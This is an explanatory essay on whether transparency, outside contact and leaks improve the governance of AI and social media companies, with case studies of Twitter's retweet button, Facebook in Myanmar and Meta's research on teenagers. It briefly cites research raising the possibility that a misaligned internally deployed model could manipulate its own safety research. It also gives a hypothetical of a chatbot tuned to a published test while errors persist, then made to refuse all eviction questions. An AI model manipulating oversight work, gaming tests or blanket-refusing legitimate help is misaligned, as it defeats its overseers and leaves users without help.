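# Opening AI companies to outside communities and whether it improves governance

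## What it means to open an AI company, and how openness could improve governance

An AI company trains and releases AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Its staff decide what a model learns from, how it behaves towards users, how safe it must be, and when to release it to the public. More than a billion people use these products, but very few could name anyone who made such a decision or say what evidence that person had.

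Researchers, campaigners, legislators and some AI companies have proposed letting outsiders see more of what the companies do. They hope this will improve governance, meaning the internal and legal rules and decisions that determine what companies build and release, and on what terms. Governments have made their own work more open for decades through public-records laws and published budgets. Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) reviewed the research on those efforts and concluded that transparency helps reduce corruption but does less to build trust in government. They also concluded that it works only under some conditions, which they could not yet identify.

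### What happens inside, and how much of it shows

To build a model, engineers (here meaning all technical staff who build or test the product, including researchers) gather text, images and computer code from the web, publishers who sell licences, paid workers, users' conversations and other models. They filter this data and train the model on it, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. Outsiders see almost none of this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they make public and found that training data and the computing power used for training were among the areas they disclosed least about.

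A freshly trained model will continue any text, whether helpful or vile. Engineers therefore train it further, on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves roughly as the company wants. Anthropic publishes a model constitution, which states the values and behaviour it trains its models to have, and OpenAI publishes a counterpart called the Model Spec. Outsiders can therefore read what each company intends and see the result by talking to the finished model. They cannot see the steps in between, including whose ratings counted and what the engineers tried and dropped.

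Companies publish more about their safety tests than about anything else, but Wan and colleagues found that they tend to report results with too little detail about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the thirteen companies adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model can score well on a test simply because the questions were in its training data.

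Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks. OpenAI scores fairly well for describing the bodies that govern such decisions and how they interact. Google DeepMind scores badly because it referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An outsider can learn from such a framework which committee decides, but not what evidence it heard before a particular release or who objected. A model can also do harm before release, because companies use new models internally first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model with the wrong aims, or one that an intruder has tampered with, could manipulate the safety research that staff are using it for.

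After release, the company monitors use and holds the records of what people ask, which complaints are common, and what misuse its filters catch. Downstream use is the other area where Wan and colleagues found companies least forthcoming. It covers what people do with a product after release and the effects on them and others. An outsider who tries to follow the whole process sees part of the middle and very little of the beginning or end.

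Much of the secrecy also applies to staff. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, described his time there in a July 2025 blog post, *Reflections on OpenAI*, which Gizmodo covered in *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company divided its Slack messaging into workspaces with different permissions, and it guarded revenue and spending figures even more closely. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to employees. OpenAI left most of its safety work unpublished, which he thought was a mistake. He blamed the secrecy partly on outside scrutiny, such as Twitter users who ran automated checks for signs of coming products.

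His account also suggests that decisions can be hard for outsiders to observe. When he first asked about the next quarter's roadmap, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there is now. Small groups started projects without asking permission. Three or four prototypes of the coding tool Codex existed before the company decided to push for a launch, and a team of about seventeen then built the product in seven weeks. In a company run like that, a visitor allowed into every meeting might still not see a decision being made. French-Owen calls his view a "little window", and he mostly saw product work, so the post is weak evidence of how senior staff weigh, say, an alarming test result.

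### Four ways of opening a company

The most familiar way to open an AI company is disclosure, in which the company publishes information or hands it over, by choice or under law. Anyone can read what the company publishes, but the company chooses the wording and, where no law prescribes the contents, the subject. Even a law may require the wrong information. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compared the aims of laws on training data with what those laws require. California's AB 2013, for example, requires companies to state whether their training data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether the data include her own name and face needs a way to query them, and no current policy gives her one.

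In an exchange, engineers and outsiders meet, explain themselves and question each other. The outsiders may come from an outside community. Its members are affected by a product but neither work for the company nor regulate it, and they can include residents, workers, users, religious groups and civil society organisations. In an exchange, outsiders can hear reasons and doubts that no published document contains. But only those present hear them, and the company usually chooses who attends.

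Access means permission, or a legal right, to examine data, systems or documents directly, or to interview staff. It allows closer scrutiny than other forms of openness, but by fewer people. For example, an embedded evaluator works for an independent organisation but sits inside the AI company, with nearly the same access as an employee. Whoever grants the access sets its terms, including what the evaluator may publish, and everyone else has to rely on what the evaluator reports.

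The company has no control over leaks. When an employee passes documents to a journalist or an official, outsiders can read the staff's internal arguments. But the leaker chooses which documents to pass on and the journalist chooses what to publish, so the public may see the worst memo without the reply to it. French-Owen's post does not fit neatly into any of the four categories, because OpenAI did not issue it and he promised readers that it would reveal no trade secrets.

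### From information to a better outcome

The case for openness assumes that information comes out, someone understands it and can act on it, the company responds, and the outcome improves. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* (Kosack and Fung, 2014) describes a similar sequence, called the action cycle, which includes the condition that what people do with the information must matter to the organisation.

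An invented example shows the many points at which openness can fail to improve governance. Suppose an AI company finds, before release, that its chatbot gives tenants the wrong deadline for contesting an eviction in one answer out of ten. If the company publishes only the chatbot's average score on legal questions, which is excellent, outsiders won't learn of the problem. If it also publishes the housing error rate, but on page 90 of a technical document and under an obscure test name, the lawyers at the tenants' union may not connect it with their clients. Even if one of them does, she may have no way to press for a fix, because her clients have to use the chatbot on the city's housing website and no regulator has authority over it. If a newspaper prints the story, the company may still ignore it because tenants bring in little revenue. The company may also train the model on the questions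 in the published test, so that the measured error rate falls while tenants go on getting wrong dates. And if it responds in good faith by having the chatbot decline every question about eviction, some tenants will ask a worse source and miss the deadline anyway.

Research on real disclosure rules has found several of these failures. *Transparent to whom* addresses understanding, arguing that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. Shen and colleagues describe three gaps: a law may require information that does not serve its purpose, as with AB 2013 and the woman looking for her own face; the authorities may not check what companies file; and accurate filings may not change anyone's conduct. They illustrate the second gap with American food labels. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content,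 yet both it and the Department of Agriculture gave up random sampling.

### Knowledge going the other way

Openness could also help if engineers learn from outsiders how people use the product and how it affects them. This can work without anyone forcing the company to act, but an engineer has to hear about the problem, believe it, and have the authority to fix it.

French-Owen's post gives an idea of what outside feedback reaches an AI company when nobody arranges to collect it. OpenAI paid a lot of attention to Twitter, and someone there would probably see and consider a viral post about the company. A friend of his joked that "this company runs on twitter vibes". Staff also tracked usage, growth and retention. Neither source would reveal the problem of the tenant with the wrong eviction date. She has no following, and she may go on using the chatbot contentedly until her day in court,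 so she would look like a satisfied customer in the figures. The builders of Twitter and Facebook had a similar blind spot.

Hearing about her might be enough at a company where small groups can start work without permission. But French-Owen says that researchers probably won't work on a problem they consider boring or already solved.

### Does seeing lead to control?

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute the assumption behind most calls for transparency, that anyone who can see into a system can understand it and therefore govern it. They list ten limits to this idea. Several concern power, since exposure works on those who have something to lose by it, and firms that trade in personal data have so far survived calls to expose them. Others concern understanding. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to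 the system and still could not identify the exact fault. Systems also keep changing, so any view of one shows only how it was at that moment. Accountability, a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences, requires people who can understand what they see and have the power to act on it. Ananny and Crawford want those people to examine how staff, institutions, users and code work together, rather than the code alone.

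The argument applies most strongly to proposals to open up the model itself, because neural networks are harder to understand than written records of decisions, such as a committee's minutes. But if OpenAI's decisions are scattered across chat channels, as French-Owen's account suggests, a company can be hard to understand too. Even good minutes would not change who holds power.

Publicity may also make people less candid, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures. People who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth and write bland reports. O'Neill held that deception damages trust far more than secrecy does, and that publishing large amounts of information does little to counter deception when readers cannot check it. She was equally critical of performance indicators. Because officials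 counted exam grades and waiting lists, British schools had reason to pick the easier examination board, and hospitals had reason to favour whatever shortened the waiting list fastest.

Under her alternative, "intelligent accountability", professionals give an account of their work to independent judges with the time and experience to assess it. She adds that the wider public needs to be able to trace a claim to its source, run some checks and ask follow-up questions. By that standard, exchange and access look better than a long published report. Her evidence is weaker than her argument, because she observes that reported mistrust grew in the same years as transparency but says elsewhere in the lectures that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they trust.

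Kosack and Fung reviewed sixteen experiments, nearly all randomised trials, in which researchers gave citizens information about schools, clinics or public works, mostly in developing countries. Eleven reported a positive effect. The most striking took place in Uganda in 2004. Communities received score cards comparing their local health services with those elsewhere and with government benchmarks, and then residents and clinic staff met to draw up a joint plan. A year later, deaths among children under five were 33% lower than in communities without score cards. The programme cost $3 a household and added no nurses or medicine. The meeting served both routes, since residents learned how the clinic was doing and staff learned what residents thought of it.

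Kosack and Fung sorted the sixteen by whether people could go elsewhere and by who was willing to improve matters.

| Situation | Experiments | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| People can choose another provider | 2 | 2 |
| No choice, but the provider is willing | 0 | – |
| No choice, and the provider is unwilling | 10 | 6 |
| Provider unwilling, officials above it willing | 3 | 3 |
| Provider and officials both unwilling | 1 | 0 |

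The only scheme in the last row recorded when Indian nurses were absent so that officials could dock their pay. It worked for a few months, until local administrators undermined it by allowing more and more "exempt" days.

These numbers are tiny, and Kosack and Fung say their scheme is not meant to predict anything. Willingness is also hard to judge beforehand. The Ugandan clinics are in the third row, yet their staff proved more cooperative than anyone had expected. AI companies are very different from village clinics, but the rows can still help us think about them. A customer who dislikes one chatbot can switch to another, but the tenant on the city's website and people harmed by someone else's use of a model cannot. They depend on the goodwill of the company or a legislature.

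The kind of information may matter as much as the setting. Where people had no choice of provider, none of the successful experiments relied on telling them about results such as test scores. Experiments that told them about inputs, such as whether staff turned up for work, succeeded in all but one case. Every failed experiment had left out information about what citizens were entitled to. If this pattern holds for AI, which is a guess, that is a problem, because AI companies publish test scores more readily than anything else. The closest equivalent to staff attendance would be how many testers there were, how long they had and whether anyone overruled them.

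### What to ask of a particular case

A published document or a public meeting is weak evidence that openness improved a company's governance. Assessing that also requires knowing who learned what, because a reporter who learns that a chatbot makes legal errors has different information from an engineer who learns that a family lost its flat. It also matters whether these people could act on what they learned, as customers, voters, officials or colleagues, and whether the product, the company's rules or the law changed afterwards, rather than just its press releases.

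It is harder to tell whether openness caused the change. The researchers in Uganda had communities without score cards for comparison, but there is no closed version of OpenAI to compare with the real one. A company that changes course after a disclosure may also be facing a lawsuit, a rival's new product or a coming election, and it may have already planned the change.

Openness also has drawbacks. Publishing usage records could expose private conversations. Shen and colleagues point out that a company that complies fully with AB 2013 raises its own risk of copyright suits, which gives it a good reason to disclose as little as possible. They add that officials who enforce paperwork requirements have less time to pursue worse conduct. Some information is less risky to publish. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that companies publish a map of their governance and a register of their decisions,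 because neither would reveal much to competitors about what the models can do. O'Neill's objection would still apply to the register, because staff who know that outsiders will read an entry may write it with those readers in mind.

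## What the builders of Twitter and Facebook did not know about their use

The harms of social media are often blamed on its builders knowing little about how their products were used. If that is right, regular contact between engineers and the people their products affect might have prevented a good deal of harm. But such contact would help with some kinds of ignorance more than others. A company may build something with effects that nobody foresaw. It may fail to absorb what outsiders report about a problem. Or its systems may grow so complex that their own builders cannot say what is in them.

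### The retweet button of 2009

Twitter's users invented retweeting before the site had a feature for it. To pass on a post, they copied its text into a new one and typed "RT" and the author's name in front. Twitter (2009) announced that it would build retweeting into the site because copying was "a bit cumbersome" and the company believed that the open exchange of information could do the world good.

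Chris Wetherell, a contractor who had previously built Google Reader, led the project. In *Building the Retweet Button*, King, one of the engineers who joined him, recalls that the team argued a good deal about whether the feature belonged in Twitter at all, what to call it, and whose photo should appear beside a retweeted post. The biggest worry, called "strangers in the house", was that the button would show users unfamiliar faces. Until then, apart from posts copied by hand, users had seen posts only from people they had chosen to follow.

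The team thought mostly about how a reader would react to the screen. In a 2019 interview with BuzzFeed News, Wetherell said the question of what people would share came up only two or three times. When colleagues imagined the button in use, they talked about earthquakes and other emergencies. He expected it to help people from underrepresented communities be heard.

The launch was careful by the standards of the time. The engineers gave the button to themselves, then to all employees, then to several thousand users with close links to employees, and then to growing percentages of everyone else. This was a good way to find software faults, but it revealed little about what a hostile crowd would do with the button, because people close to Twitter's staff were unlikely to misuse it.

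Wetherell saw such a crowd in 2014, when his saved Twitter search for the word "journalism" began to fill with the slogan of Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Participants used retweets to gang up on a target and spread a false picture of her faster than she could respond. The technologist Andy Baio collected 316,669 Gamergate tweets over 72 hours and found that about 69% were retweets. Wetherell told a small circle of social media engineers about his worries, and one replied that they didn't need to think about it. By 2019 he was comparing the retweet button to a loaded weapon in the hands of a four-year-old. He still didn't want to abolish it, because people with money could then pay popular users to spread their messages. He suggested instead that platforms suspend retweeting for groups of users who regularly amplified awful posts.

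Wetherell and King were both recalling events from a decade or more earlier, but they agree on what preoccupied the team. How much harm the button did is less certain. People were already retweeting by hand, and Baio's percentage cannot show how many of those posts would have spread anyway. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes an experiment that removed reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months around the 2020 American election. The volunteers saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic claims about sharing and politics, but it has little bearing on Gamergate, which harmed the people targeted rather than the readers.

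Three researchers had studied retweeting in the spring and summer of 2009, and talking to them would have given Twitter's engineers a better picture of existing habits. One of them, boyd (2009), complained in *Twitter Re-Design* that the new retweet button did not support many of the practices they had found. But her complaint was not about harassment, and the women who experienced Gamergate could describe it only five years later. When nobody foresees an effect, contact with outside communities can mainly shorten the time between the first harm and its discovery. Companies can also look for such effects themselves, as Meta's researchers did before Frances Haugen leaked their work in 2021 and as AI companies do when they study chatbot conversations.

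Twitter made retweeting easy again in 2020 even after measuring the effect of making it harder. Before that year's election, the company prompted users to add a comment whenever they retweeted. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets and commented retweets together fell by 20%, which slowed the spread of misleading information. The company dropped the prompt in December, explaining that the comments added little context, since 45% of the additional ones were a single word.

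### Facebook's arrival in Myanmar

In 2012 about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, and a SIM card cost more than $200. Then the government let foreign phone companies in, the price fell to as little as $2, and operators offered Facebook without data charges. Many people used no site except Facebook. The country was also coming out of decades of military rule. Most of its people were Buddhist, and it had long discriminated against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country.

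Facebook did not publish yearly counts of the people who reviewed Burmese posts for it. The fullest source is Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), whose reporters read employees' messages in a private Facebook group. David Madden, who founded the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, estimated early user numbers in Frontline's interview *David Madden*. Two later histories, Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* and Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, add figures for other years. The last row below pairs Facebook's own reviewer count, from Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), with the number of users in Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*.

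| Date | Facebook users in Myanmar | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A few hundred thousand | Possibly 1 | Frontline; Rio |
| Mid-2014 | Probably under 1 million | 1 | Frontline; Reuters |
| Early 2015 | No figure | 2 | Reuters |
| Late 2015 | 7.3 million | About 4 | Reuters; Kissane |
| 2017 | At least 15 million | No figure | Kissane |
| June 2018 | 18 million | About 60 | Reuters |
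| November 2018 | About 20 million | 99 | Warofka; Frontier Myanmar |

The sources differ on when the first reviewer started. Rio cites Reuters for a hire in 2013, but the Reuters article mentions a lone contractor in Dublin in 2014. A start around the end of 2013 would fit both. Kissane writes that Facebook had one reviewer "for years", but that can't have meant much more than a year or two, since a second began in early 2015. Nobody disputes that there were about four at the end of 2015, or some 1.8 million users for each reviewer. By late 2018 there were 202,000 users for each, still well above the worldwide average of 115,000 that Rio gave Frontier Myanmar.

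### Posts that the company could not read

At first, Facebook users could post in Burmese, but the form for reporting a post was in English. Translating the form solved only part of the problem, because computers encode Burmese in two incompatible ways: the international standard, Unicode, and a local system called Zawgyi. According to *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), over 90% of the country's phones used Zawgyi and could not properly display Facebook's help pages, which were in Unicode. Zawgyi also lets people type the same word in more than one way, which makes it harder for software to recognise slurs. Facebook's translation tool rendered a Burmese post that called for killing all "kalars", an insult for Muslims and people of South Asian origin, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

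Facebook relied mainly on users to report bad posts, so these faults also distorted its view of the problem. Madden pointed out that anyone at headquarters who judged the problem by the number of reports would miss much of it.

In July 2014 a false rumour spread that a Muslim tea-shop owner in Mandalay had raped a Buddhist woman. A nationalist monk, Ashin Wirathu, shared it on Facebook, and two people died in the riots that followed. The Irish Times' *False Facebook reports about alleged rape sparked fatal Myanmar riots* (2025) recounts what happened inside the company, drawing on a memoir by Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. A case officer in Dublin doubted that the posts broke the rules but could not read them. A manager tried to reach the Burmese contractor, who was at a restaurant without his work laptop. At least seven hours passed before Wynn-Williams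 found a way to get the posts removed through headquarters in California. Myanmar's government had meanwhile blocked Facebook. Her book is hostile to the company, but Meta, Facebook's owner, did not contest the story when the newspaper asked. It replied that the facts had been public since at least 2018 and that it had been too slow to act.

### What outsiders told Facebook

Facebook had heard about the danger before that night. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary filmmaker, went to its headquarters to warn Elliott Schrage, the vice president of communications and public policy, about hate speech in Myanmar. He put her in touch with the company's internet-access project and with two officials. She told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem.

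Matt Schissler, a researcher, spoke with Facebook staff repeatedly during 2014. He and other activists pointed out a page with a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims" in its title, and Facebook removed it. They also shared a private Facebook group with employees, where they could see the reporting system fail. One member reported a photo of an aid worker in a post that called him a traitor to the nation. Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. After six weeks of complaints, an employee explained that the member had reported the photo and not the comment above it.

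Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and Madden in May. Madden told his audience that Facebook risked becoming in Myanmar what radio had been in Rwanda, where broadcasts played a key part in the genocide. Mia Garlick, who ran policy for the region, wrote to him afterwards that colleagues had debated the talk and taken it seriously. In January 2017, seven months before the army's campaign began, Phandeeyar's staff met the company again and told it plainly that its system for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work.

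Facebook acted on some of this. It helped local groups publish digital stickers that encouraged kinder speech and translated its rules into Burmese, though according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* the translation appeared 14 months after Garlick promised it. Madden had wanted changes to the product itself. Rio says these did not come because the warnings went to policy staff, who had neither the training nor the authority to fix the product. Those staff produced educational material and dealt with complaints one by one.

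### The findings of 2018 and what Facebook changed

Marzuki Darusman, the chairman of a United Nations fact-finding mission, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's written report is more cautious. In it, the investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. They did not determine how far posts had led to violence and asked for an independent examination. They also regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech specific to Myanmar, which was needed to judge the company's response.

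At the request of local organisations, Facebook had commissioned its own review from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR interviewed 60 people in Myanmar, along with Facebook employees, and kept editorial control. According to a summary by Warofka, a Facebook product policy manager, BSR concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. BSR also found that Facebook was now taking the right steps and could not solve Myanmar's problems alone. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, called the review "anodyne" and suggested that journalists had read it as a confession partly because of Warofka's covering note.

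By then Facebook had changed more in a year than in the previous four. It had a Myanmar team that included engineers, and its number of reviewers had grown from about four at the end of 2015 to 99. It banned Wirathu, and Jamieson and Whittaker (2018) reported in *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'* that it also banned several top military officials. It stopped offering Zawgyi to new users and began removing false rumours that could contribute to imminent violence. In late 2017, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar before any user reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, it found 63% this way. These percentages exclude hate speech the company missed, and in August 2018 Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims.

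These changes followed a refugee crisis, a UN inquiry and questions to Mark Zuckerberg in the US Senate, after years of meetings had achieved far less. When Zuckerberg credited Facebook's systems with catching incendiary messages in September 2017, six local groups wrote to him, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and he apologised.

### Did Facebook lack knowledge, or ignore it?

One objection to blaming ignorance is that Facebook had been warned, as its own account largely concedes. Garlick said that the company had been too slow to respond to concerns from civil society and academics. Su added practical reasons why users reported so little, including the fonts, the reporting tools and unfamiliarity with the rules. But activists had been describing faults in those tools since at least 2015. While preparing *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International asked Meta what it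 had done after the Mandalay riots. Meta declined to discuss the years before 2017 because of pending lawsuits, so it remains unclear who inside the company weighed the warnings and what they decided.

A reviewer in Dublin, however, cannot tell from a general warning which posts to remove. WIRED also found that some people doubted the early warnings because they feared the government would use hate speech as an excuse for censorship, a reasonable fear given its record. Some facts were also hard for outsiders to establish. Phandeeyar told Facebook in 2017 that people were misusing the site deliberately and systematically. The New York Times later reported, in an article excerpted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar military were prime operatives behind systemic, highly secretive Facebook campaign*, that the army had been running a covert operation there for half a decade.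 Finding that out took an investigation, which Facebook was well placed to conduct because it held the account records.

Still, Facebook could have bought much of the knowledge it lacked by hiring people who read Burmese. At its worldwide ratio of reviewers to users in 2018, Myanmar's 7.3 million users in 2015 would have needed about 63 reviewers. Reuters reported that reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned up to $1,000 a month. At that rate, 63 reviewers would have cost roughly $760,000 a year in wages, and Facebook earned $15.9 billion in 2017. Recruiting Burmese speakers abroad was difficult, but Facebook hired dozens once it decided to. Before then, its staff could not read Burmese because nobody at the company had the job of checking whether it had suitable reviewers for each new country, a gap reported by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, whom Kissane cites.

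The objection is therefore mostly right. People who knew Myanmar were in regular contact with Facebook for years but gained no power over the product. The narrower claim that they were talking to the wrong employees still holds. An engineer responsible for the reporting form might have fixed the confusion between photo and comment after one conversation. A Burmese speaker could also have prevented a later mistake. WIRED reported that when Facebook began deleting posts that contained "kalar", it overlooked that the word also appears in the Burmese for lentils. But neither an engineer nor Madden could have hired sixty reviewers.

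### The data hearing of 2022

In a lawsuit over Facebook's handling of private data, which arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a court ordered the company to hand over the data it had collected about the plaintiffs. Facebook supplied mostly what any user could get from its "Download Your Information" tool, and in 2020 the judge ruled that this was not enough. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, then tried to find out where else personal data might be stored. In March 2022 he questioned two senior Facebook engineers, Eugene Zarashaw and Steven Elia, about 55 of the company's internal systems. The Intercept later reported on the transcript.

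Zarashaw, an engineering director, did not believe any single person could say what the systems held. Finding out would take "a significant team effort", and tracing one user's data through the advertising systems would take several teams. Garrie assumed someone had a diagram. Zarashaw answered that Facebook's engineers rarely made them and that the code often served as its own design document, which had terrified him when he joined. Even checking whether the download tool left anything out would take more work than creating the file.

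Zarashaw said only that no one person knew, which leaves open whether the company could find out. Meta's spokesperson said it was no surprise that a single engineer couldn't answer. Facebook had also fought to keep this data out of the case, so it had a reason to make the search sound hard. But in a 2021 internal document leaked to the news site Motherboard, Facebook's own staff had written that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. They concluded that the company could not confidently promise outsiders not to use particular data for a particular purpose. Facebook would have had the same difficulty complying with a law that required it to disclose such uses.

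Zarashaw would not have learned where users' data was by meeting them. A user may notice a symptom, such as an advertisement that reflects something she never told Facebook, but only people with access to the code can trace its cause. Fixing the problem takes dull internal work, such as drawing the diagrams and keeping them up to date, and a company has little reason to pay for that work until someone insists. Garrie could insist because he had technical expertise and a court's authority. Even so, the lawsuit was in its fourth year when The Intercept published its account.

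## Meta's internal research before and after the 2021 leak

In 2014 Facebook had almost nobody who could read Burmese, but by 2019 its researchers were asking teenagers how its app Instagram made them feel. They found reasons for concern, which the public learned about only after an employee copied their slides. This suggests a different explanation for social media's harms, which is that the company studied them and kept the results to itself. If so, meeting worried parents would have taught its engineers little that they couldn't already read on the internal message board. Publishing the research might have helped more, as long as the company kept doing research once it knew outsiders might see it.

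### What the leaked slides contained

Frances Haugen, a product manager, left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to American officials and The Wall Street Journal. Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) described the company's research on Instagram in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*. The researchers had run focus groups, diary studies and online surveys. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Teenagers also blamed Instagram, without prompting, for increases in anxiety and depression. The researchers thought some of these problems were specific to Instagram, because it encourages people to compare their bodies and lives with those of others.

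The "one in three" figure describes only girls who said they had problems with body image, because the researchers asked only those girls about Instagram. Kamenetz (2021) reported in *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens and mental health* that the figure came from about 150 respondents in a survey of a few thousand users. The surveys also relied on teenagers' own views of what caused their feelings, and a girl who felt worse after an hour on Instagram cannot know how she would have felt after an hour of television.

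Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, made similar points in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021). Some of the work had involved only 40 teenagers. On eleven of the twelve problems surveyed, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse; the exception was body image. Her correction is fair, but it doesn't change the body image finding, and girls who already dislike their bodies are the users a product team would most need to know about. Facebook published two of the slide decks, with notes playing down their conclusions, only after the newspaper had described them.

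The company also had a better survey, which asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. Teenagers could answer it without having to work out what had caused their moods. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, helped to design it. He told senators in 2023 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had reported an unwanted sexual advance in that seven-day period.

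### Hearings and laws

Instagram suspended its plan for a children's version within two weeks of the newspaper's story. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to employees that a company that wanted to ignore research would hardly have built such a large research programme. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would lead them to conclude that it was safer not to do such research.

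Congress held many hearings but passed little legislation. Senators wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, a transcript of a Senate session on 9 September 2025, shows the bill's sponsors still promising to pass it. California passed a law on the design of services for children in 2022, but a federal judge blocked it the following year.

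The European Union went further with its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create and gives researchers a right to some of the platforms' data. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament while it was considering the law. But the European Commission had proposed the law nine months before the newspaper's story appeared, so her leak can at most have strengthened the case for it.

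### New rules for Meta's researchers

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021. According to *Meta suppressed research on child safety, employees say* (Swaine and Nix, 2025), in The Washington Post, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children, politics, gender, race and harassment, six weeks after the leak. Meta's lawyers suggested that researchers could limit the risk of such research by involving a lawyer, which might make their messages confidential under attorney-client privilege, or by describing findings more vaguely, without words such as "illegal".

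The newspaper relied on documents that six current and former employees had given to Congress. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets and testified at the September 2025 hearing. Sattizahn said that lawyers restricted topics, questions and methods before a study began, sometimes watched as researchers collected data, and afterwards altered reports or demanded that findings be removed. Meta also closed off internal groups, so he could no longer easily share safety findings with colleagues on other products.

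A lawyer told Savage what she could study. She could not tell the senators what percentage of children were harmed in virtual reality because Meta had not let her find out. She had also proposed Project Horton, a study of users' true ages. The chief technology officer approved it and the company set aside more than $1 million, but the project was later cancelled without explanation. She believed that better information about age would have forced Meta to close many accounts, lowering the usage figures it reports to shareholders.

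Sattizahn testified that his team learned in Germany that children using the headsets had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. A spokeswoman said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

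The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A privacy rule could have required Meta to delete a recording of a child, but a researcher could still have reported, without names, that a family described such an approach. A count of approved studies doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed. The whistleblowers saw mainly one division, and some lawyers at any large company will read reports with a lawsuit in mind. But the restrictions the whistleblowers describe go beyond ordinary editing, because they applied before anyone had collected data.

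### "The opposite is more likely"

Two of the six employees had stayed at Meta and kept their names secret. Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta's leaders on 22 July about the two, Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge. Their lawyers alleged that Meta had dismissed them for cooperating with Congress. The lawyers said Meta gave a reorganisation as the reason, although each man was, as far as they knew, the only person on his team to be dismissed. DeFriez had shared the Washington Post article on an internal site, and the human resources department deleted his post. Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August. The lawyers represent one side in an employment dispute, so their account needs checking.

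Grassley's letter also quotes Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, who answered questions from staff in early February 2025. Bosworth told them that people who leak often expect to pressure the company to change, but that "the opposite is more likely." The Verge obtained a recording and published his remarks on 7 February.

He was talking about leaks in general, and a manager who wants fewer leaks has a reason to say they don't work, whether or not that is true. The remark is better evidence of how Meta's leaders wanted staff to think about leaking than of how they respond to leaks. If the remark does describe their practice, that practice is bad for governance, because an employee's warning would become less likely to succeed once outsiders knew it was right.

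### The verdicts of 2026

Meta's leaders had less choice about how to respond to the courts. Many American states sued Meta in 2023. In *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, Ortutay (2026) traces the investigation behind the main federal lawsuit to the 2021 newspaper reports. Lawsuits also brought out far more records than Haugen had copied, because courts can order a company to hand them over.

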